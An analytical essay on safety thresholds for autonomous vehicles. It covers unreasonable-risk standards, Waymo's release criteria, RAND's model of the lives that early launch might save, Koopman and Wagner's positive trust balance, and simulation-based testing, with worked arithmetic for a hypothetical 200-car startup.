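Engineering standards mostly avoid comparisons with humans. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic failures in road vehicles, defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk," where an unreasonable risk is one that society's moral concepts make unacceptable in the context. ISO 21448 extends the idea to cars that work as designed but have incomplete specifications or limited sensors. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, the developer defines acceptable risk in its own safety case.

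Somebody still has to decide which risks are unreasonable. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to make that decision before releasing new software. Some concern the engineering process, such as whether staff have finished the hazard analyses and dealt with known bugs. Another compares predicted collision rates at each level of severity with human rates. Others cover traffic law, pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and cars that stop where they shouldn't.

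One criterion compares the software with an attentive driver. Engineers simulate conflicts that another road user starts, then score whether the software would crash and how badly. They do the same for a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict.

No single criterion decides whether Waymo's safety board approves a release, and the board can approve one with limits. It can cap the total mileage, divide the mileage unevenly among cities, or exclude driving in dense fog. These limits reduce how many people are exposed to an error that the reviewers missed.

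A company can apply the "absence of unreasonable risk" threshold before launch, and it covers dangers that don't show up in a crash count. Its weakness is that the company sets the targets and then judges whether it has met them. Favarò and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, publish no numerical targets because they say industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Until they agree, two companies could both claim to meet the threshold with cars that have very different crash rates.

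### Almost no crashes that are the car's fault

Some people think that a machine should cause almost no crashes. The option closest to this view in the British consultation was a car as safe as a human driver who does not cause a "fault accident." Only five respondents backed it, according to the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales. Transport for London went further because it aims to eliminate all deaths and serious injuries on the city's transport network by 2041. In the United States, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) predicted that some people would regard anything short of eliminating risk as a compromise.

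Counting only at-fault crashes is a poor way to measure safety, though it has some appeal because a company can control what its own cars do but can't stop a drunk driver from hitting them. Koopman and Widen describe a case, modeled on a real robotaxi crash, in which the car turns left at night in front of a speeding driver. Its software predicts that the driver will slow down and turn off, and when that prediction turns out to be wrong, the car stops in the driver's lane. The company blames the other driver for speeding, but a cautious driver would have waited a few seconds before turning. A fleet that brakes for no visible reason could also be hit from behind twice as often as human drivers are without ever being at fault.

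They would require the fleet to beat human drivers on both at-fault crashes and all crashes. That seems right, and it removes most of the appeal of counting only at-fault crashes. It is nearly impossible to prove that a fleet meets a threshold close to zero. The car-parts supplier Mobileye calculated that proving a thousandfold reduction in deaths would take about 30 billion miles of testing.

### Four hard cases

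A driverless fleet could reduce total deaths while killing more pedestrians. Suppose that human drivers would kill 100 people over some distance, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot, and that the fleet would kill only 50, but 40 of them on foot. The fleet is safer than the average human driver, has a positive risk balance and meets a 10 percent margin. It fails a 75 percent margin, but only because of its total deaths, not because more of them are pedestrians. It would fail the draft British principles, under which makers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

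The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving thought that programming cars to minimize the number of victims in unavoidable crashes could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. The commission compared this to vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it harms a few. The imaginary fleet fails this test because people who only walk would face twice the danger and get nothing in return, though someone who often rides in cars and seldom walks might still accept it.

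A robotaxi in San Francisco followed the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it, an error no sober human would make. A fleet could occasionally make such errors and still crash far less often than human drivers. It would pass every threshold that counts only crashes, but it would fail the behavioral thresholds if the tests happened to include a situation that triggered the error.

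The law commissions were uneasy about this because society treats a drunk driver's crash as a crime, but under a low standard a similar crash by a machine would become an accepted part of the business. Koopman and Widen add that courts don't excuse a person's homicide because that person has saved 1,000 lives.

A strange death is no worse for the victim than an ordinary one, so strangeness alone shouldn't count for much in judging how safe the car is, though it should count for more in judging how sure the company can be of that safety. If a car misinterprets a bus, its engineers learn that they were wrong about what its software can interpret, and every other car in the fleet runs the same software.

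A fleet can be safer than human drivers overall but more dangerous in one city. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles in each of two cities. The fleet drives 9 million miles in the first city and has 9 injury crashes, where humans would have had 36. It drives 1 million miles in the second and has 8, where humans would have had 4. In total it has 17 crashes, 58 percent fewer than the 40 humans would have had, but its crash rate in the second city is twice the human rate.

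This is the easiest of the four cases, because the company can leave the second city and keep the benefit in the first. The threshold should therefore apply to each city separately. Judging cities separately weakens the evidence, because each new city starts with few miles and a small sample can be misleading. Koopman and Widen are concerned that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around one small, poor district, the Tenderloin. But they also say the district is one of the busiest for emergency calls, so part of the cluster may be due to fire engines being there more often.

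**Breaking the law without crashing.** Tesla programmed a driving system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and had to recall it. If a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end crashes, a threshold based on crash rates would favor them, but they would still count against the car under the British principles and Waymo's criteria. Koopman and Widen think a company that finds a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it. But they accept that a car may have to break a normal rule to make room for a fire engine, so perfect obedience can't be the threshold either.

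### Whether a net saving of life is enough

Koopman and Widen conclude from cases like these that a positive risk balance is necessary but insufficient. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls avoiding a net increase in harm only "table stakes." Koopman and Widen add that the car must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups, must almost never drive negligently, must conform to industry safety standards, and must not have any particular behavior that is unreasonably dangerous. The company must also deal with ethical questions, such as whether its safety drivers will take the blame for its software. Their *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* therefore defines a system as acceptably safe if it meets all of its safety constraints, as shown by a safety case. Under this definition, a car can't make up for endangering pedestrians by protecting its passengers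 very well.

The obvious reply is that people will die while the company works through the list of conditions. If a fleet would halve deaths, each year spent meeting another condition means deaths it would have prevented. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* addresses this concern. The Department for Transport similarly argues against demanding more than careful and competent driving, because a higher standard would delay the safety benefits.

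The strength of this reply depends on the condition. Making a car stop at stop signs takes little work and should delay nobody for long. Proving statistically that no group is worse off takes a great deal of driving. If pedestrians account for a fifth of deaths, the company needs five times as many miles to show that their death rate is no higher than before as it needs to show the same for all deaths, or about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death. A regulator could sensibly require the company to fix the problem if it finds that a group is worse off, without requiring proof in advance that none is. The reply also depends on the saving being real, which a startup that hasn't launched can only forecast.

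### What different groups accept

In summer 2019, Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND to help it work out how to establish that automated vehicles are acceptably safe, and which approaches appeal to which groups. The unit's test car had killed the pedestrian in Tempe the year before, and Uber had an obvious interest in the answer. For *Safe enough*, Blumenthal, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2020) consulted companies, government observers, safety researchers and nonprofits, and surveyed the public. Laura Fraade-Blanar, one of the RAND researchers, later helped write Waymo's release criteria.

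The study distinguishes between measuring safety, examining the company's processes, and setting thresholds. Blumenthal's *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety* describes measurement as the "gold standard but elusive," partly because there is too little data on crash outcomes. Developers also know much more about their cars than anyone else. *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by two members of the RAND team, argues that companies need common ways to measure safety, because it is hard to tell which of them are safe enough when each uses its own.

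The British consultations show roughly which groups prefer which threshold. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents and some insurers favored the standard of a careful and competent driver. Cycling UK wanted cars never to drive in a way that would lose a learner points in a driving test. Uber asked for known targets, even if they changed over time. In workshops for the Department for Transport, members of the public described good driving in terms of behavior rather than statistics, and were more willing to accept "careful and competent" once they understood that it meant better than average.

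### What a startup could show before launch

Before its first driverless mile, a startup has no driverless crash record, so it can only predict whether its car will beat the average driver or the attentive one, have a positive risk balance, clear a fixed margin or cause almost no crashes. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA told the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart that nobody had ever been able to compare a new transport system's accident rate with an old one's before deploying the new system widely. Until wide deployment, in its view, a safety standard is "a guiding philosophy" rather than a test.

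A startup can show that its car behaves like a careful and competent driver in the situations examiners try. It can show in simulation that the car avoids collisions at least as well as an attentive driver, though only in the conflicts its engineers thought to include. It can also open its hazard analyses and bug records to an outside reviewer, who can assess the process side of the unreasonable-risk threshold. Testing with safety drivers can reveal that a car falls short of any of the thresholds, but it can't prove that the car meets the ones based on crash rates.

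A startup could get its first evidence about crash rates soon after it removes the safety drivers. Goodall calculates that 222,400 miles without a crash of any kind would show, with 95 percent confidence, that a car crashes no more often than the model driver. A hundred cars driving 150 miles a day would cover that distance in about 15 days. But that record would provide very little evidence about the rate of deaths.

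## The argument that waiting costs lives

A startup that waits for statistical proof that its cars are safe may wait for years, while ordinary crashes keep killing people. Mark Rosekind made this point at a symposium in 2016, when he ran the US road safety regulator, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). He said that 35,200 people had died on American roads the previous year, and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect cars. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Goodall considers a similar argument that even research on the ethics of these cars could lead to deaths if it delayed their arrival.

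The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Human drivers kill a great many people.
2. The new cars are at least slightly safer than human drivers when they launch.
3. Early use makes the cars improve faster.
4. Early use leads to wide use sooner.
5. No public backlash undoes the gain.
6. Delay therefore costs lives.

A car that is slightly safer than human drivers saves a few lives straight away, whatever happens later. But in the published estimates, nearly all the lives are saved in decades when much better cars have replaced most human driving. Those estimates depend on the claims about improvement, adoption and backlash, which are much harder to check than the number of road deaths.

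### The RAND model

The best-known estimates come from a simple model. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, compare the deaths each year in a future with automated vehicles and in one without them. In outline, the calculation for a future with them is:

deaths in a year = human-driven miles × human death rate + automated miles × automated death rate

The user chooses how fast total driving would grow without automated vehicles, how much safer human-driven cars become, when automated vehicles arrive, how widely they spread, and how much extra travel they cause. The user also sets how safe automated vehicles are at first, how fast they improve, and whether cars already on the road receive the improvements. The model predicts none of these values. RAND put a version online as the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Scenario Explorer* (2017) so that people could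 try their own assumptions. It described the forces involved as "deeply uncertain."

Kalra and Groves compared allowing the cars when they are 10 percent better than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent better. They made this comparison under 500 combinations of assumptions.

Over the short term, launching at 10 percent saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the futures. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports the gain as thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Over the long term, waiting never saved more lives than launching early, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The two choices led to about the same number of deaths only when the cars improved quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves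 thought implausible.

RAND's article on the research works through two of the futures.

| | Launch in 2020 | Launch in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The cars that launch in 2020 become about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035. Under the cautious policy, cars are about that safe by 2040, five years later. Most of the extra half million lives saved must therefore come from having the cars in use for longer. If use grows in a straight line to 80 percent of all miles and then stays there, by 2070 the early launch has produced the equivalent of 24 years of fully automated driving and the late launch 12. That ratio of 2 to 1 is close to the ratio of lives saved, which is 1.9 to 1.

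Improvement still matters, because cars that stayed only 10 percent better would save few lives. But the example gives little support to the idea that launching early saves lives mainly by improving how the cars drive. It also compares launches 20 years apart, while a startup is more likely to be choosing between launching now and testing for another six months or two years.

When Kalra and Groves published their research, Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving startup, and had been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND, which funded the report from donations and its own income, disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had any influence on the report. The tie is a reason to look closely at which scenarios the researchers chose to explore, but it casts less doubt on the arithmetic, which anyone can rerun with other assumptions.

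### Safety at launch as an assumption

The model requires its user to enter how safe the cars are at launch, a number that a startup doesn't have. Kalra and Groves acknowledged this gap, and RAND describes it as a "critical unknown," saying that nobody has an accepted method for telling when a car has become safer than a human driver. The model can therefore show that launching a car 10 percent safer than a human driver is better than waiting, but it can't help a company find out whether its car is that safe.

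Defenders of early launch can correctly reply that their argument is about expected deaths, so a company needs a good estimate rather than proof. But the estimate has to allow for the chance of being badly wrong. Suppose a startup's best guess is a death rate 10 percent below the human one, and the true rate is equally likely to be half or double that guess. The true rate is then either 0.45 or 1.8 times the human rate, for an average of 1.125. The expected death rate is therefore 12.5 percent above the human one, because doubling a rate adds more deaths than halving it removes.

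Competition makes the problem worse. If ten startups have equally good cars and each launches when it estimates that its cars are 10 percent safer than human drivers, the companies that overestimate their cars' safety will launch first. A bigger margin would protect against both problems, since a car that its engineers believe is 80 percent safer can be twice as dangerous as they think and still be much safer than human drivers. This is a good reason to consider 10 percent far too small a margin for a company working from simulation and supervised driving.

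### What the cars replace

Human drivers kill many people, and RAND attributes more than 90 percent of crashes to human error. This suggests that a computer could prevent most crashes, but the figure doesn't count the new errors that computers make. Zipper (2026) points out in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that driverless cars have driven into floodwater and through an active crime scene. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, told Zipper that about 95 percent of the situations in which automated vehicles crash or disengage are routine for humans.

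As with a positive risk balance, the gain depends on what the new cars replace. An anonymous reader of the blog Brad Ideas objected that robotaxis would mostly replace taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who probably drive drunk less often than other drivers. The reader had no crash statistics for taxi drivers, but if those drivers crash even slightly less often than the average driver, a 10 percent safety advantage could disappear.

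Some robotaxi trips don't replace a car trip, so they add to total driving. Zipper calculates that if the cars are 20 percent safer per mile but increase total driving by 30 percent, crashes rise by 4 percent, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. If the cars are 10 percent safer, an increase in driving of just over 11 percent cancels the benefit. Kalra and Groves included extra travel among their model's inputs, but people who repeat its headline numbers often leave it out.

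Empty driving makes up nearly half of Waymo's miles in California, and it matters even for a small fleet. If a robotaxi drives two miles for each mile its rider would have driven, its crash rate per mile has to be half the rider's to leave pedestrians and other drivers no worse off. Human taxi drivers also drive without passengers, so a robotaxi adds fewer empty miles when it replaces a taxi.

Human driving could also get safer in the meantime. Zipper lists automatic traffic cameras, devices that stop drivers from speeding, smaller SUVs, protected bike lanes and better public transport, many of them cheap and quick to introduce. Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. Bailey and Erickson (2019) argue in *Selling AI* that promoters' claims about lives saved steer the discussion away from such alternatives.

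That is a good objection to a government that delays building bike lanes because it expects robotaxis. It is weaker against a startup, which can't redesign the streets of Helsinki or any other city. The startup's engineers could work on speed limiters instead, but if they don't, delaying the cars won't get any bike lanes built.

### One startup with 200 cars

A startup with a small fleet would save far fewer lives by deploying early than the national estimates might suggest. Suppose it has 200 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, or 10 million miles in total. American drivers cover about 80 million miles per death, according to Zipper, so they would cause about 0.125 deaths over 10 million miles. If the startup's cars had a 10 percent lower death rate, they would save about 0.0125 lives a year, or one life every 80 years.

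| The car's death rate | Expected effect of the fleet |
|---|---|
| Zero | One life saved every 8 years |
| Half the human rate | One life saved every 16 years |
| 10% below the human rate | One life saved every 80 years |
| 10% above the human rate | One extra death every 80 years |
| Twice the human rate | One extra death every 8 years |
| Ten times the human rate | About one extra death a year |

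If the startup waits a year to gather better evidence, the expected number of extra deaths as a direct result is close to zero. The same is true if it launches a car that is slightly worse than human drivers. But even a perfect car could save at most the 0.12 people a year whom human drivers would have killed, while the possible harm from a flawed car has no such limit. If the company isn't sure whether it has missed a serious flaw, the possible harm from launching is therefore greater than the possible direct benefit.

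Injuries are frequent enough to matter sooner. Human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over the same 10 million miles, at the benchmark rate for the cities where Waymo operates. A fleet with a 10 percent lower rate would prevent about four of those crashes a year, and a fleet with twice the human rate would add about 38.

The case for an early launch by one startup therefore rests on how the launch affects the rest of the industry. In *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, published on Brad Ideas, Brad Templeton, who writes about driverless cars, gives the figures that make this case look strongest. He imagines a mature industry whose cars drive a trillion miles a year and go 500 million miles per death. Those cars would kill 2,000 people a year, while human drivers would kill 12,500 over the same distance. Each year of delay in reaching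 that point would mean 10,500 more deaths, or about 29 a day.

On these figures, a startup that brought the mature industry forward by a day would save more lives than its own 200 cars could save in two centuries, even if they never crashed. If it instead delayed the industry by a day, it would cause as many deaths as a day's head start would have prevented.

One more company may not bring forward the date when self-driving cars are widely used. A startup might do so by lowering fares, serving cities that the larger companies ignore, or proving that a cheaper set of sensors works. Templeton argues that law tends to follow technology, so the cars have to be on the road before governments write the rules they need. But Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Baidu already have cars on the road and would keep expanding while a startup finished its testing. A startup launching now therefore has a much weaker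 claim to be speeding up the whole industry than the first company to launch driverless cars had.

A similar doubt applies to what the company learns by deploying early. Templeton expects developers to learn from one another's serious mistakes, because these happen in public. But a company keeps most of its cars' data private, so the improvement mostly benefits its own cars. A fleet of 200 may never become a large part of the industry. It is also unclear whether the company needs driverless miles to learn.

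A later launch also need not delay widespread adoption. Kalra and Groves assumed that nearly perfect cars would spread faster than mediocre ones, but their late launch still saved fewer lives because it came 20 years later. With a delay of one year, slightly faster adoption could make up most of the difference. If cars launched early took 40 years to reach 80 percent of miles driven, cars launched a year later would need to take 39 years to reach that share on the same date.

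The risk of public backlash could be a reason to deploy later. Kalra warned that a single crash, even of a fairly safe car, could anger the public enough to shut the industry down, and that this might lead to more deaths in the long run than any other outcome. Kalra thought the right policy was probably somewhere between launching cars that are just better than average and waiting for nearly perfect ones, which is more cautious than the model's main result. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* likewise treats public trust as necessary for the industry to improve safety at all.

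Templeton accepts the risk of backlash but finds it hard to predict. Uber stopped all its testing after its car killed a pedestrian, while several deaths in Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, did not seem to slow Tesla's sales. A startup can't put a reliable number on this risk. Since 29 lives depend on each day the industry gains or loses, the startup's unknown effect on the industry is far larger than the number of lives its own cars would save, and it could save lives or lose them.

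### Launching cars that are worse than human drivers

Some people extend the argument to cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. Kalra raised this possibility in a 2016 RAND commentary, calling it a "not quite there" standard. If driving on public roads makes the cars improve fast enough, they could become safer than human drivers sooner and save more lives in total, despite causing more deaths at first. Kalra also mentioned benefits other than safety, such as letting people do something useful while they travel. In a second RAND commentary later that year, Kalra attributed disagreement about this idea to Americans' different values rather than to bad reasoning.

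Brad Templeton makes the most extreme version of this argument on his blog, Brad Ideas. He imagines a car 80 times as dangerous as a human driver, with one death per million miles, that kills 100 people during its first 100 million miles. If a mature industry would save 10,500 lives a year, those deaths would be worth accepting if early deployment brought that industry forward by about three and a half days. The early deaths are few because the cars drive relatively few miles at first. Templeton compares the cars to teenagers, whom we let drive although they are dangerous because they have no other way to become safer adult drivers.

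The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the benefit of hastening a mature industry so large that it would justify almost any launch. If the startup's 200 cars had twice the human death rate, they would cause one extra death every eight years. Bringing the mature industry forward by one hour would save slightly more than one life. Nobody can tell whether a startup's launch would move that date by an hour, or in which direction. The argument is a poor guide to whether a particular company should launch, because its conclusion depends on an effect so small and unmeasurable.

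Templeton calls for "aggressive development with reasonable prudence" and concedes that if nobody ever builds a car safer than a human driver, the deaths along the way will have been for nothing. Templeton also describes sending cars out without safety drivers as very risky, says that well-funded companies can afford safety drivers, and suggests that they probably speed up development by recording mistakes. So even this argument for taking risks on public roads mainly supports more supervised driving. It supports removing safety drivers only when supervision itself is slowing the company down, which may well be the case for a startup short of cash.

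Koopman answers the comparison with teenagers in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* by imagining a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Young drivers are a small share of today's drivers, they grow out of their bad driving within a few years, and other drivers often compensate for their mistakes. A large fleet of immature self-driving cars would have none of these safeguards. This is a strong objection to expanding a fleet that drives poorly, but a weaker one to running 200 cars, provided the company really would stop at 200 until the cars improved.

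In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2018), Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, philosophers at Monash University, argue that the law should ban human driving once driverless cars put other people at less risk than human drivers do. Until the cars are safer than human drivers, they think it is unethical to sell them. Their view doesn't allow accepting some deaths now to prevent more later, which a supporter of early launch would consider a mistake.

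An anonymous reader of Templeton's essay doubted that many cars spend long being only slightly worse than human drivers. In the reader's view, companies either do the work properly and produce a car that is better than humans within its operating conditions, or do it badly and produce one that is much worse. Templeton replied that improvement gets harder as cars get safer, so going from slightly worse than humans to better takes time. Neither had data. If the reader was right, a startup whose car still seems worse than human drivers probably has a serious problem to fix before it launches, and more driverless miles would be a dangerous way to find it.

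Kalra noted that makers might build cars only as safe as the rules require, even when the standard is to match the average human driver. A lower standard would further weaken the pressure to make cars safer, unless it came with a deadline for improvement.

### Musk's "morally reprehensible" delay

Elon Musk (2016), Tesla's chief executive, wrote in *Master Plan, Part Deux* that it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay the release of a system that, "when used correctly," was already significantly safer than a person driving alone. He was explaining why Tesla had released Autopilot, which needed a human driver to watch the road, though people sometimes cite the passage as a defense of launching driverless cars early.

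Musk condemned two reasons for delay, fear of bad press and a calculation of legal liability. Neither applies to someone who waits because the evidence of safety is weak. His argument also assumes that the system is safer than human drivers, which is in dispute for any new self-driving car. As evidence, Musk wrote that Autopilot would soon have driven more than twice the 89 million miles that Americans then drove per death. Average drivers would cover twice that distance without a death about one time in seven, so even a record with no deaths would have been only modest evidence that Autopilot made them less likely.

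In the same document, Musk was much more cautious about true self-driving. He expected the software to be far better than the average human driver well before regulators approved it, and worldwide approval to require about 6 billion miles of driving. At the 3 million miles a day Tesla's fleet was then covering, that would have taken about five and a half years.

### The public-health version

Since late 2025, doctors have based the argument on crash data rather than forecasts. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that Waymo's data on about 100 million driverless miles had seemed almost too good to be true. After looking at the data, he wrote in *The New York Times* that driverless cars were a public health breakthrough.

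Bruce Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, in Schneier on Security, quotes Slotkin comparing self-driving cars to a drug in a clinical trial. Researchers sometimes end a trial early because the drug works so well that continuing to give other patients a placebo would be unethical. Schneier also presents the opposite comparison, and finds both compelling. A co-author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* thinks that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as the testing of autonomous vehicles has had.

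Slotkin's comparison with medicine is the better one for cars with a long record. Patients die during many trials of good drugs, and the test is whether fewer die with the drug than without it. A count of deaths in autonomous vehicles means little without an estimate of the deaths that human drivers would have caused. But the comparison is also an argument against launching without evidence, because a company has to test its own drug before it can benefit from stopping a trial early.

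In May 2026, Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organized an open letter that 18 other clinicians initially signed. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that they urged governments to remove unwarranted barriers and named efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts and elsewhere. They relied on a peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees, which found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Slotkin said neither organizer was being paid for the campaign or had a financial interest in an autonomous vehicle company.

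Waymo (2026) estimated in March that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days while driving more than 4 million miles a week. A startup driving 10 million miles a year would prevent about two such crashes a year if its cars were as safe as Waymo's, and about one every five years if they were 10 percent safer than human drivers.

### Whether Waymo's record can support another company's launch

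Waymo's record helps a startup by showing that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers in city traffic, which some people had doubted. An investor or regulator should now consider a new company's plans more likely to work. The startup may also learn from the record which methods are worth copying.

The record is much weaker evidence about whether the startup's own car is safe. The startup has different software, probably different sensors, and its own procedures for testing, maintenance and remote assistance. A maker of generic drugs can rely on the original company's trials because it can show that its product has the same active ingredient and reaches the blood in the same way, but nobody has an equivalent test for two driving systems. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates. If the miles a company drove with its old software are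 doubtful evidence about its own new software, they are even weaker evidence about a competitor's.

The doctors' letter is more careful about this than some of its supporters are. According to Axios, it calls for standard federal reporting by all companies, so that people can compare their safety, and for rules that encourage deployment where the data supports it. A startup that hasn't launched has no such data, and by the letter's reasoning it can't rely on Waymo's.

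Waymo's success also weakens the case for launching cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers in cities where Waymo already operates. In March, Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A startup whose cars had 10 percent fewer would still have five times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo. Passengers who switched to the startup from human-driven taxis would make the streets slightly safer, but if more than about one in eight of its passengers came from Waymo and the rest from average human drivers, the launch would increase the number of injury crashes.

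## Whether the evidence can be gathered only by deploying

A startup that can't rely on Waymo's record needs its own, and it can't collect driverless miles without deploying driverless cars. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, call this a "cyclic dependency" because only large-scale operation would remove the uncertainty about a car's crash rate, and that uncertainty is a reason not to operate at that scale.

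Carmakers have traditionally assumed that a car's design is safe enough when the first one is sold and, recalls aside, won't need to change during the production run. Koopman and Wagner doubt that a company can justify this assumption for software that learns from data. Each update would also need new evidence of safety, and no company could afford to repeat a full-scale road test every time.

Even a very large test program could miss a rare danger. Koopman and Wagner imagine a company that records 100 million miles of driving, uses the recordings to simulate 10 billion miles, and checks the simulator against 10 million miles of road tests, all without incident. A danger that turns up on average once every 100 million miles still has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the recordings.

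One missing danger would hardly matter, but there may be many. If there were 1,000 dangers, each that rare, about 370 would be missing from the recordings, and the fleet would meet one of those every 270,000 miles or so. If one in 100 of those encounters killed somebody, the missing dangers alone would cause 3.7 deaths per 100 million miles, more than three times the human death rate. The 1,000 and the one in 100 are invented because nobody knows the real figures.

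### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner's solution keeps the safety target but lowers the confidence a company needs at launch. The company must still expect its car to do less harm than human drivers, but it may launch despite a real chance that the car will do more, provided the company meets four conditions that Koopman and Wagner collectively call "positive trust balance."

Before launch, the company has to analyze, simulate and test as much as it reasonably can. It can then say the car is safe as far as it knows, though its estimate of the car's safety will still be uncomfortably uncertain.

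The startup also has to engineer the car rigorously. Established standards cover the conventional software. Good practice in machine learning is still developing, but some mistakes are well known, such as training the software on data later used to test it, which inflates the results.

Once the cars are operating, the company has to use what happens on the road to become more confident in their safety and to fix problems. It tracks safety performance indicators, which are measures, such as near misses, tied to particular claims about the car's safety. A carmaker can usually wait for a clear pattern of crashes before recalling a model, but Koopman and Wagner think a company that launched with this much uncertainty has a duty to respond to every incident.

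The last condition is a strong and open safety culture. The other three depend on it, since a log of near misses is no use if managers don't want to hear about them.

Under positive trust balance, Koopman and Wagner do not allow a company to set low standards on the promise that updates will fix the bugs, or to use the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse for skipping well-known practices elsewhere. The company also must not launch a car that it knows or suspects to be unacceptably dangerous and then wait for several fatal crashes before acting. These rules exclude the "not quite there" standard that Kalra discussed, under which cars start out worse than human drivers.

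The proposal seems right about what a company can know on launch day, but under it the public would have to accept a promise in place of some of the evidence. Outsiders can inspect test results and bug records, but they have no way to check in advance how managers will behave when a near miss threatens an expansion. Near misses also give warning only if they are much more common than crashes.

### What a company can learn before it launches

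Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, described its testing in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), shortly before it first sent trucks out with nobody aboard. The report covers the main methods open to a startup.

Driving with a safety driver shows how real people respond to the vehicle, such as whether they understand what it is doing when it merges. Aurora's safety drivers also flag events that the software could learn from. Koopman and Wagner suggest comparing the number of near misses in road testing with the number of accidents that the safety driver had to prevent. It is encouraging if the software resolves most close calls without the driver's help. But a supervised fleet encounters few rare events. Aurora's trucks had never come across a person lying in their lane, so the company staged that on a test track.

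Replaying recorded drives is a cheap way to check new software. Aurora's staff label a piece of debris in old footage, and engineers then check whether each new version detects it. This catches an update that makes the software worse at something it used to do well. But a recording contains only situations the trucks have already encountered. The other drivers in it also can't react to the new software, so if a new version brakes earlier than the old one, the recording can't show whether the car behind would have stopped in time.

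Simulations can also include events that were never recorded. Aurora's engineers make many variations of rare events, and they use a federal catalog of crash types to build events the trucks have never encountered. Aurora also reconstructed fatal truck crashes from 2018 to 2022 on its first route, between Dallas and Houston. In 29 of them, its software could have been driving the truck that started the crash, and Aurora found that the software would have prevented all 29. But these crashes and the federal catalog, like Waymo's reconstructions in Arizona, cannot reveal mistakes that only a computer would make.

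A company can stage only the dangers that somebody has thought of, whether on a test track or in a simulator. Aurora gives the example of a developer who never considered that a truck might carry windmill blades.

### The Michigan test

In the methods above, the company tests its own car. Liu and colleagues developed a test for outside examiners that combines a driving exam with simulated traffic. They used it to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They first reported results in 2025 and published a revised version in October 2026.

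The exam covered 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic and merging into a roundabout. The examiners ran each case three times and failed the software on a skill if it crashed even once. Autoware passed six. It never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but when pedestrians crossed elsewhere it hit them in 79 percent of tests.

Autoware then drove about 3,500 laps in simulated traffic. The simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, as people do, and Liu and colleagues adjusted how often this happens until the drivers crashed about as often as real ones in Michigan, roughly three times per million miles. To produce crashes in fewer miles, the program picks the nearby driver best placed to cause one and makes that driver more likely to do something dangerous. It corrects for this by giving the resulting crashes less weight. If it makes a driver 1,000 times as likely as in real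 life to run a red light, a resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash.

Autoware's estimated crash rate was about one every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had designed a test for. In a small roundabout, when another car edged in at one particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

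This shows that outsiders can identify a dangerous system without putting anyone at risk and without the developer's help. It doesn't yet show that they can confirm a system is safe, because Liu and colleagues ran only Autoware through the simulated traffic, and a day or two of supervised driving would be enough to expose a car that crashes every 330 miles. It is harder to tell a car with half the human crash rate from one with twice that rate.

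The researchers also gave Autoware the true position of every car and pedestrian instead of making it work them out from camera and laser data. A system could do well in this version of the test and still fail to see a cyclist at dusk. Liu and colleagues also explain that the program chooses dangerous moves by estimating whether a human in the test car's place would crash. It therefore doesn't add more of the situations that would confuse only a computer, and these come up about as rarely as they do in ordinary traffic.

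The researchers also tried part of the exam on a real Tesla running its supervised driving software, using a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten tests. But a car that fails one such test in ten on average would pass ten in a row about 35 percent of the time.

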